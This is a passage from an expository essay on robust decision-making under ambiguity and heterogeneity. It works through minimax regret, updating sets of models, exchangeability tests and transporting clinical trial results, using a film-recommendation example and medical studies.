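Cheng shows in an appendix to the 2022 paper that this rule can do worse after the set is correctly narrowed, even in a choice between a bet and a fixed payoff. The bet pays 1 if the next user likes the film, and the fixed payoff is 2/3. At first, the probability of a like may be anything from 0 to 1. The largest expected regret is 2/3 for the bet, when that probability is 0, and 1/3 for the fixed payoff, when it is 1. The decision-maker therefore takes the fixed payoff.

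Now the data narrow the probability to between 3/5 and 1. The bet's largest expected regret drops to 2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15, while the certain payment's stays at 1/3, so she switches to the bet. If the true probability is 3/5, switching lowers her expected payoff by 1/15. Under the worst-case rule, she would have valued the bet at 3/5 and so kept the certain 2/3.

Cheng sees this as a new reason to prefer the worst-case rule, but it is a reason only for people who already accept the standard of never doing worse than the benchmark. Someone who minimises regret can answer that she risks losing 1/15 but may gain 1/3, and that it is strange to insist on this standard when the benchmark is so cautious.

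### Choosing a whole plan in advance

In the approach that the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950, the decision-maker chooses a plan before she sees any data, stating what she will do after each possible record. She judges the plan by its expected payoff under each model, averaged over the records that the model might produce. The approach does not address how she should revise her beliefs. Most later work on robust statistical decisions evaluates only the plan that uses data. Cheng also compares that plan with what the decision-maker would have done without data.

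The next table applies Wald's approach to choosing between the aggressive and the mild recommendation after 30 responses. Regret here is the shortfall from the best recommendation under the same model. Regret for a needlessly mild recommendation is largest when the sampled users have marginal 3/5 and all later users have marginal 1.

| Plan | Lowest expected payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
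| Always mild | 0.167 | 1.50 |
| Aggressive after 16 or more likes | 0.164 | 0.26 |
| Aggressive after 13 or more likes | 0.139 | 0.03 |
| Always aggressive | 0.000 | 0.17 |

The plan with the highest minimum payoff is to ignore the data. Any plan that might recommend aggressively earns a little less than 1/6 if the film has low appeal, and higher payoffs in other cases don't raise that minimum. The best cut-off is 13 likes under minimax regret, a criterion Leonard Savage proposed in 1951.

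The cut-off of 16 comes from the augmented i.i.d. test at 95%. It does worse on regret than recommending aggressively whatever the data show, because the platform risks giving up 1.50 per user to avoid a loss of 0.17. Cheng's standard does not count this as a fault, since a needlessly mild recommendation is no worse than the benchmark. But 13 is the right cut-off only for these payoffs, and the platform would have to work out a new plan for each decision. Cheng's revised set depends only on the data and the initial set, so the platform can use it for every decision.

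In the 2000s, Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye applied minimax regret to choosing treatments from trial data, where it also leads to cut-off rules. In those problems the regret disappears as the sample grows. The same happens when the platform chooses between aggressive and mild recommendations, because a long record separates low from high appeal and the aggressive one is best whenever appeal is high. But some regret remains when the platform must include or remove the film. Even if it knows that the appeal is high, including the film may lead to a regret of 1/5, and removing it may lead to a regret of 1. If it includes the film with probability 5/6, the largest expected regret is 1/6, and more data cannot reduce it.

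Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, applied minimax regret to beliefs instead of actions. A person wants to know which of two states holds and receives *n* signals, all with the same unknown accuracy, which may be anything from 1/2 (worthless) to 1. She decides in advance what probability to report after each possible set of signals. Her regret is the squared difference between her report and the one she would make if she knew the accuracy. Che and colleagues avoid the worst-case payoff rule because, as the table shows, the worst accuracy is always 1/2, so under that rule she would ignore the signals.

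With one signal in favour of a state, she should report 3/4, halfway between the correct reports for a worthless signal (1/2) and a perfect one (1). If the true accuracy is only 0.6, this report gives the signal too much weight.

In large samples, the worst case is a random choice between worthless signals and signals that beat chance by about 0.8/√*n*, which is an accuracy of 50.8% for 10,000 signals. Someone who knew the accuracy of such signals could learn something about the state from them, but the decision maker cannot reliably distinguish them from noise. Her largest regret therefore stays above zero for every sample size. If the accuracy is fixed at some number above 1/2, she eventually learns the true state, but her caution slows her down. Her error shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n), where C is larger for more accurate signals. Cutting her error from 1% to 0.01% takes about four times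 as many signals, while someone who knew the accuracy would need at most about twice as many.

All the signals in this model have the same accuracy, so the result does not cover people who differ. But Reshidi and colleagues found lasting ambiguity among critics of unknown reliability, and Che and colleagues attribute it to a worst case that varies with the record. They argue that if the worst case had been one process fixed before the scores came in, people would have learned the state completely, even if the signals differed in accuracy. This is an argument for choosing the plan in advance, whichever cautious rule one applies to it.

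### Keeping faith with earlier judgements

Walley's coherence does not allow models to be dropped for poor fit, and it conflicts with Cheng's standard. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if user 31 likes the film, and a manager can agree now to buy it for 0.55 if at least 16 of the first 30 users like the film. If the film has low appeal, the sale goes ahead about 2% of the time and the manager loses 0.004 on average. If it has high appeal, the manager gains at least 0.04 on average. Under coherence, the manager should refuse this agreement because one model gives an expected loss, and should also refuse to buy the ticket at that price after seeing 16 likes.

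Cheng's standard favours the purchase, at least in the large share of cases where the record isn't misleading. The two standards differ on whether a small chance of error under one model should rule out a gain that is probable under all the others.

A related requirement is dynamic consistency, which means that updated preferences must respect planned choices (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011, *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*). The table shows how discarding models can violate it. Before the data, a platform using the worst-case rule prefers the plan of always recommending mildly to the plan with the cut-off of 16, by 0.003. After 16 likes, if the platform has dropped the low-appeal model, it abandons its plan of always recommending mildly.

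Keeping every model does not solve the problem. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if users 1 and 2 have the same reaction to the film. Its lowest expected value over the initial set is 0.52, when each user likes the film with probability 3/5. The manager therefore plans to refuse an offer of 0.35 for the ticket after user 1 responds. But if user 1 likes the film, user 2 may like it with probability only 1/3, so the ticket's worst-case value falls to 1/3. If user 1 dislikes it, user 2 may be certain to like it, and the worst-case value falls to 0. Under prior-by-prior updating, the manager sells the ticket in both cases.

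One remedy is to restrict which initial sets are allowed. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) reports that someone who follows the worst-case rule is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is *rectangular*, meaning that she can combine any permitted distribution for the next outcome with any permitted continuation after each result. The paper suggests enlarging a set that isn't rectangular to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the ticket example, the enlarged set allows user 2's marginal to be 1/3 after a like and 1 after a dislike. The ticket is then worth only 1/9 from the start, and selling it for 0.35 no longer contradicts any plan.

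This remedy prevents the platform from learning anything about later users, because the enlarged film set no longer requires appeal to be either low for everyone or high for everyone. The set permits marginals of 1/3, 3/5 and 1 for every user after every record.

Epstein and Schneider avoid this in their 2007 model by first specifying which distributions the decision-maker will allow for the next outcome after each record, once she has discarded the explanations that fit badly. They then build the whole set from these distributions. The resulting set is rectangular, so she can learn and still keep to her plans. But it no longer describes what she thought possible about people at the outset, because it has her updating rule built in. It can contain models in which one person's outcome depends on everybody else's, even if she is sure that people do not influence one another.

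*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) allows any initial set of models, but the decision-maker applies Bayes' rule to only some of them, and which ones she uses depends on her preferences, what she has observed and the options she has. For the ticket, a manager could update only the model in which everyone has marginal 3/5. Under that model the ticket is worth 0.60 after a like and 0.40 after a dislike, so the manager keeps it as planned. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends such rules to other ways of choosing under ambiguity, including minimax regret.

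The drawback is that the same person may treat a model as possible for one decision and as irrelevant for another on the same day. Cheng rules this out by assumption. Without the assumption, the platform could easily meet Cheng's standard by using the revised set for monotone decisions and the initial set for all others. It would then never do worse than the benchmark, but it would keep removing a film that every later user was certain to like. This suggests that the standard is too lenient to be the only one.

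### If the true model is missing from the initial set

All of Cheng's guarantees assume that the initial set contains the true model. Economists call the Bayesian counterpart of this assumption a "grain of truth". Cheng's assumption is weaker, because the decision-maker has to list the possible models but not assign them probabilities.

Sometimes the data show that the assumption is false, because no model in the initial set matches the observed share of likes. The error is more dangerous when the data cannot reveal it. Suppose the sampled users have marginal 3/5 and all later users have marginal 1/3. The initial set excludes this combination, but the sample looks exactly like that of a film with high appeal. The platform therefore drops the low-appeal model and recommends aggressively, which earns 0. The benchmark decision, a mild recommendation, would have earned 1/6, because the benchmark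 allows for later users with marginal 1/3 whatever the earlier ones were like. The benchmark can fail too. If later users have marginal 1/5, the mild recommendation earns only 1/10, though the aggressive one loses 2/5 per user.

The improvement over the benchmark therefore comes from assuming that observed and future users have something in common, and the same assumption leads to worse decisions when it is false. The platform could protect itself by adding models in which appeal changes after the sample. But if it adds enough of them and chooses by the worst case, it returns to the benchmark and makes a mild recommendation whatever the record shows.

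## What can show how much people differ

Every way of revising the initial set assumes something about how far apart people's marginals may be. The platform assumed that users' marginals for a film with high appeal are 3/5 or 1, and anyone who uses Walley's coin model has to choose *d*. Some data can inform such assumptions, but a long list of single responses from different people can't.

### One answer from each person

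Suppose half of a population would say yes to a question with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. An interviewer picks people at random and asks each once. The answers are then i.i.d., and each is a yes with probability 0.5. Every possible record of answers has the same probability as it would if everyone in the population said yes with probability 0.5, so no sample with one answer per person can distinguish the two populations.

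The answers still give slight evidence of how much people differ if the interviewer questions a fixed group of 100 people, 50 of each type, in random order. Differences between people lower the variance of the number of yeses, which is 16 for this group but would be 25 if everyone had marginal 0.5. The interviewer sees only one total, though, so if the two possibilities start out equally probable, the best guess based on that total is right about 55% of the time.

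A larger group would not help. Han and Niles-Weed proved in *Approximate independence of permutation mixtures* (2024) that if everyone's marginal stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, the statistical distance between a randomly ordered group and an i.i.d. one has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the size of the group. Extreme differences are an exception. If 50 people are certain to say yes and 50 are certain to say no, the number of yeses is always 50, which happens only 8% of the time when everyone has marginal 0.5.

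### Asking the same people again

A second answer from each person makes the difference visible. If everyone has marginal 0.5, a person says yes twice with probability 0.25. If half have 0.2 and half have 0.8, the average probability of two yeses is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. The excess of 0.09 is the variance of the individual probabilities, because

average of p_i² − (average of p_i)² = variance of the p_i.

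The two answers also agree 68% of the time instead of 50%. With about 45 people, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this difference about 80% of the time.

An interviewer who keeps only the totals can repeat the whole survey with the same 100 people and check whether the variance of the totals is 16 or 25. This takes about 65 rounds to be equally reliable, or 6,500 answers instead of 90. If each round uses 100 new people picked at random, the variance is 25 in both cases, so the interviewer can't use the totals to tell them apart.

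Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, examined what more answers per person add. With *t* answers per person, a large sample reveals only the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*t*. Suppose that in another population 18% of people never say yes, 18% always do, and 64% have marginal 0.5. The first three averages are the same as in the half-and-half population, so three answers per person cannot distinguish the two. With four answers, 22.0% of people say yes every time in the new population and 20.6% in the old one. This small gap matters a good deal under the worst-case rule, because the lowest marginal is 0 in the new population and 0.2 in the old one.

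Tian and colleagues showed that the error in the estimated distribution can shrink in proportion to 1/*t*, and that no method can do better in general. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces the problem to a 1969 paper by Lord and proves that maximum likelihood achieves the same rate when each person gives few answers. This method avoids the difficulty Neyman and Scott identified by fitting one distribution for the whole population, as Kiefer and Wolfowitz did.

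Tian and colleagues asked whether puppies in some litters are more likely to be male than puppies in others, treating each puppy's sex as a repeated answer from its litter. In data on about 8,000 litters from the Norwegian Kennel Club, the probability *p* that a puppy in a given litter is male had an average of about 0.497. The average of *p*² was about 0.249, close to the 0.25 that would result if every litter had *p* = 1/2. They could not distinguish the distribution of *p* from a single spike at 1/2, but they would have needed somewhat more data to detect small variation reliably.

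All of this assumes that one person's answers are independent once we know that person's marginal. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, half of them will say yes twice even if everyone started with marginal 0.5, and the interviewer will wrongly infer that people differ as much as possible. A film platform can hardly avoid this problem, because few users give a fresh response to a film they have already rated. It could use responses to similar films, but then it has to assume that a user's marginal is about the same for each film.

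### Do some patients respond better than others?

Medical researchers often infer differences between patients from data that cannot show them. In *Painful dichotomies* (2016), the statistician Stephen Senn discusses a review in which 59% of patients were free of headache two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 49% after a placebo. These figures could mean that the drug works for one patient in ten, but they also fit a model in which all patients are alike and the drug shortens everyone's headaches, from an average of 2.97 hours on placebo to about 2.2 hours on paracetamol. Senn thinks the second model is almost certainly false, but points out that only careful measurement of repeated headaches in the same people could show that the drug's effect varies from person to person.

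The *number needed to treat* is the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to have a good outcome, which here is ten. Senn (2018), in *Personal perils*, argues that a common misreading of this number has caused confusion about the scope for personalised medicine. Schork's figures, which suggest that many drugs help few of the patients who take them, are based on numbers of this kind. Such numbers measure the average benefit but not how many people receive it.

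Sorting patients into "responders" and "non-responders" has the same weakness. In asthma trials, a patient may count as a responder if lung function improves by at least 15%. Senn (2014), in *Responder despondency*, notes that patients with improvements of 14% and 16% could easily swap categories if measured again.

Researchers can separate lasting differences from such fluctuations by giving each patient both the treatment and the placebo more than once, in random order. Hayes, Alhulaefi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* with 15 healthy men, who drank nitrate-rich beetroot juice on two visits and nitrate-depleted juice on two others. The nitrate lowered systolic blood pressure by 7 mmHg on average. The standard deviation of the individual effects was also 7 mmHg, with a 95% interval of 3 to 9. If the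 effects are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 7 means that about one man in six gets no reduction, while a standard deviation of 3 means about one in a hundred. Diastolic pressure fell by 6 mmHg on average, but the trial found no clear individual differences in that effect.

The 60 visits were enough to show that the men differed, but not to measure by how much. Such trials are rare, which Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2018) call surprising given the interest in precision medicine. Their paper, *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, describes a plan for one with 300 patients. *Response heterogeneity* explains that the design is often too long and expensive, or unethical, and that the effect of one treatment must wear off before the next begins. Researchers also cannot repeat a heart attack or an operation in the same patient to compare treatments.

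### What groups and order reveal

If each person gives only one answer, the analyst can still prove that people differ by comparing groups. Suppose that, in a very large sample, 65% of phone users and 35% of television users like a film, and the groups are the same size. The overall share of 50% alone would allow any variance of individual marginals from 0 to 0.25. The gap between the groups raises the lower limit to 0.15² = 0.0225. The upper limit stays at 0.25 however many groups the analyst compares, because every user could still be either certain to like the film or certain to dislike it. For the same reason, finding equal shares in every group wouldn't prove that people are alike. To lower the upper limit, the analyst needs repeated answers from the same users.

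Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, found a related effect of labels. In their model, people learn about a state of the world from sources of varying quality, and they know how quality is distributed. If the sources become more varied while the average stays the same, people learn more only if they can see which source each signal came from. Without that information, what they learn depends only on the average source, so it doesn't change.

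The order in which people answer is another kind of label. If the keenest viewers respond first, likes become rarer over time, and a test of exchangeability can pick this up. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed such a test from the idea of a gambler who bets against exchangeability. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes how it works:

1. For each new response, compute a p-value, which shows how the response ranks among all responses so far, with ties broken at random. If the responses are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
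2. Let a gambler with a capital of 1 bet on where the next p-value will fall, at odds that would be fair if the responses were exchangeable.
3. Raise an alarm if the capital ever reaches 100. Under exchangeability, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%.

Suppose 10% of early viewers liked the film and likes get the lowest p-values. A new like then has a p-value below about 0.1. If 40% of viewers start to like the film, such values appear about four times as often as expected, and a gambler who bets on low p-values soon multiplies their capital. The guarantee holds however often the platform checks that capital, so the platform can monitor responses as they come in.

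Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, constructed a different test for yes-or-no records. They compute the ratio

R is the average probability of the record when each answer may depend on the one before, divided by the highest probability of the record under any i.i.d. model.

If the record is i.i.d., the denominator is at least the record's true probability. R therefore never exceeds the capital of a gambler making fair bets, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is again at most 1%. The same bound holds for every exchangeable sequence, because de Finetti's theorem shows that such a sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones.

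One simulation drew 5,000 answers with a 0.1 probability of yes, then 5,000 with a 0.4 probability. The answers were all independent, but the test still rejected exchangeability, with evidence corresponding to a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ by the end. Yeses were more common in the second half, so over the whole record a yes followed about 34% of yeses but only 22% of noes. The test also rejected exchangeability for 4,404 days of rain records from North London.

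The test raises an alarm both for the London data, where one wet day makes the next more likely, and for the simulation, where the marginals differed but no answer influenced another. A platform that gets an alarm therefore knows that order matters, but it still has to find out whether its viewers changed or began to copy one another.

A test that detects no differences is harder to interpret. If the simulated answers had arrived in random order, they would have been exchangeable and no valid test could have reliably detected the differences. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) makes the same point about Vovk's test. Shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable but not i.i.d., and the gambler then loses money. Ramdas and colleagues add that if only the first person has a different marginal, the record contains too little information to show it. Their basic test also misses a record that repeats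 two noes and two yeses forever, since a yes follows a yes exactly as often as it follows a no. They describe extensions that use more of the earlier answers and would detect this pattern. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) notes that nobody has proved that the gambler's capital in Vovk's approach will eventually grow when exchangeability fails.

### From the sample to other people

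Even complete knowledge of the sample would not determine what to expect from people outside it. Suppose an interviewer learns that half of the sample has marginal 0.2 and half has 0.8. If a share *w* of the next group has marginal 0.8 and the rest have 0.2, that group's average marginal is 0.2 + 0.6*w*. This can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, because the sample alone does not determine *w*. If the interviewer picks both groups at random from one population, *w* will be close to one half. Otherwise, she needs some other link between the groups to infer *w* from the sample.

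Drug trials usually lack random selection, and Cheng cites Charles Manski's 2013 work for the point that participants often differ from later patients. When researchers know which characteristics change a drug's effect, they can estimate the effect for each type of participant and then reweight:

effect in the new population = Σ (effect among participants of type *x*) × (share of type *x* in the new population).

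Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for people under 60 and by 5 points for older people. In a trial where 80% of participants are under 60, the average gain is 17 points. If only 30% of later patients are under 60, the formula predicts an average gain of 9.5 points.

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes ACTG 175, a randomised trial of four HIV treatments in which combination therapy raised the share of patients who survived two years without a serious event by 13 percentage points. When researchers carried the result over to a US cohort of patients at an early stage of infection, the estimated gain fell to 10 points. Besides randomisation, the method assumes that every type of patient in the new population had some chance of joining the trial, which researchers can check. It also assumes that, among patients with the same measured characteristics,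 joining the trial was unrelated to how they would fare. The paper treats the 10-point estimate as exploratory, partly because researchers cannot check this second assumption and did not fix their analysis in advance.

The new population may itself be a sample. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) extends results from the CODIACS Vanguard trial to All of Us, a large American research cohort with electronic health records. The paper calls this *transportability* because researchers recruited the two groups separately, and it reserves *generalizability* for trials whose participants come from within the target population. It also distinguishes the cohort from the population it represents. A doctor who uses the result relies on both the link from trial to cohort and the link from cohort to patients.

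Taking part in a trial can also change what people do. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (2025) considers two medications for opioid addiction when patients may be less likely to take them as prescribed outside the trial. Researchers often have no data on this, so they must use outside knowledge to specify the relative difference in adherence, as a range or a probability distribution. Suppose that 30% of patients who keep taking a medication relapse, that 70% of those who stop relapse, and that 80% of patients in the trial keep taking it. The trial's relapse rate is then 38%. If adherence outside the trial could be anywhere from half as high to the same, the forecast relapse rate there ranges from 38% to 54%.

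*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) allows for unexplained differences, whatever their cause. It limits how far the distribution of outcomes may differ between the trial and the target population among people with the same measured characteristics and treatment, then calculates the range of average effects possible within that limit. In a simplified version for the HIV trial, the survival rate under each treatment may differ from its adjusted estimate by up to *δ* percentage points. The gain of 10 points then becomes a range from 10 − 2*δ* to 10 + 2*δ*. Ignoring sampling error, combination therapy helps the new patients on average if *δ* is below 5.

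### Which group does a new person belong to?

Adjusting for characteristics raises the question of which ones to use. In 1866 the logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. If Englishmen with consumption make up no more than a tenth of each group, both statistics are compatible with all of them being harmed and with all of them benefiting, so a doctor can't tell from the statistics what to advise such a patient. A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it's unclear which frequency should guide the forecast. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

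Hans Reichenbach sensibly proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. But narrowness and reliability conflict, because each further characteristic makes the members of a group more alike and also leaves fewer of them, until the group contains one person and a single outcome. The doctor has to stop before then and judge that the remaining differences do not matter much. Brock and Durlauf's complaint about growth regressions also applies here, since nobody can list every way in which countries or patients might differ.

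Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability, not only those that define probability as frequency. A Bayesian who judges people exchangeable has chosen a reference class. Someone who works with a set of models has a little more freedom, because she can put a person in a broad group and set a limit on how far that person may differ from the group's average, though she then has to defend that limit.

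The sample cannot put an upper bound on how much people outside it differ from those in it, so evidence for a bound has to come from elsewhere. Suppose researchers applied the results of 20 earlier trials to new populations, later learned the truth each time, and found that the largest error was 8 percentage points. If the new case is exchangeable with those 20, the chance that its error will be larger than all of theirs is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. This gives the bound an empirical basis, but it relies on the same kind of assumption as before, now about populations instead of people. That assumption could fail if the population is unusual or the drug works in a new way.

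Using knowledge of causes also requires assuming that people are similar. A pharmacologist may know from past studies that a drug's effect depends on one enzyme and that the enzyme varies little between people, but applying this to new patients assumes that they are similar to the people in those studies.

This is David Hume's problem of induction, and no statistical method removes it. The reasoning would be circular if the only reason to believe that later users resemble earlier ones were a forecast that already assumed it. But the 20 earlier results are separate evidence, and they could have come out badly. They justify the bound to anyone who accepts that the new case resembles the old ones, and that resemblance is often easier to argue about than the bound itself.

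### The bound at which a decision changes

When people cannot agree on a bound, they can calculate how large the bound would have to be to change the decision. In Walley's coin model, where the probabilities of heads on two tosses can differ by at most *d*, the lowest forecast after a very long run with 60% heads is 0.6 − *d*. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and needs a probability above 0.5 will therefore accept a bet on heads only if *d* is below 0.1.

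With fewer tosses, sampling error reduces this margin. The next table uses the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval when 60% of tosses are heads.

| Tosses | The bet survives if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Limit | 0.10 |

After 100 tosses, the bet is acceptable only to someone who is practically certain that all tosses are alike. After 1,000, the bet is much more robust, but beyond 10,000, more tosses add almost nothing, and an argument about *d* would help more than another million tosses.

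The critical bound depends on the decision as well as the data. Suppose 60% of a very large sample like a film, and each later user's marginal probability of liking it may be up to *δ* below 0.6. The aggressive recommendation is better than the mild one whenever the probability of a like exceeds 0.4, so the platform can recommend the film aggressively as long as *δ* is below 0.2. For a bet that needs a probability above 0.5, *δ* would have to be below 0.1.

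Reporting the critical bound lets readers with different views use the same result. If one reader thinks *d* is about 0.02 and another thinks it is about 0.05, both will take the bet after 10,000 tosses without having to settle their disagreement. If the second reader instead thinks *d* is 0.15, the two will at least know what they disagree about.

A difference of 0.1 may be large for coins and small for film audiences, so we still need something to compare it with. Visible differences between people can help. Suppose different people toss the coin, and in a long record the morning tossers get 70% heads and the afternoon tossers get 50%. Then *d* must be at least 0.2, and the bet that it is no more than 0.1 fails. If both groups get 60%, the bet passes this check, but *d* could still be larger than 0.1. Both groups might contain the same mixture of techniques, or the next person might toss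 in a way that nobody in the record did.
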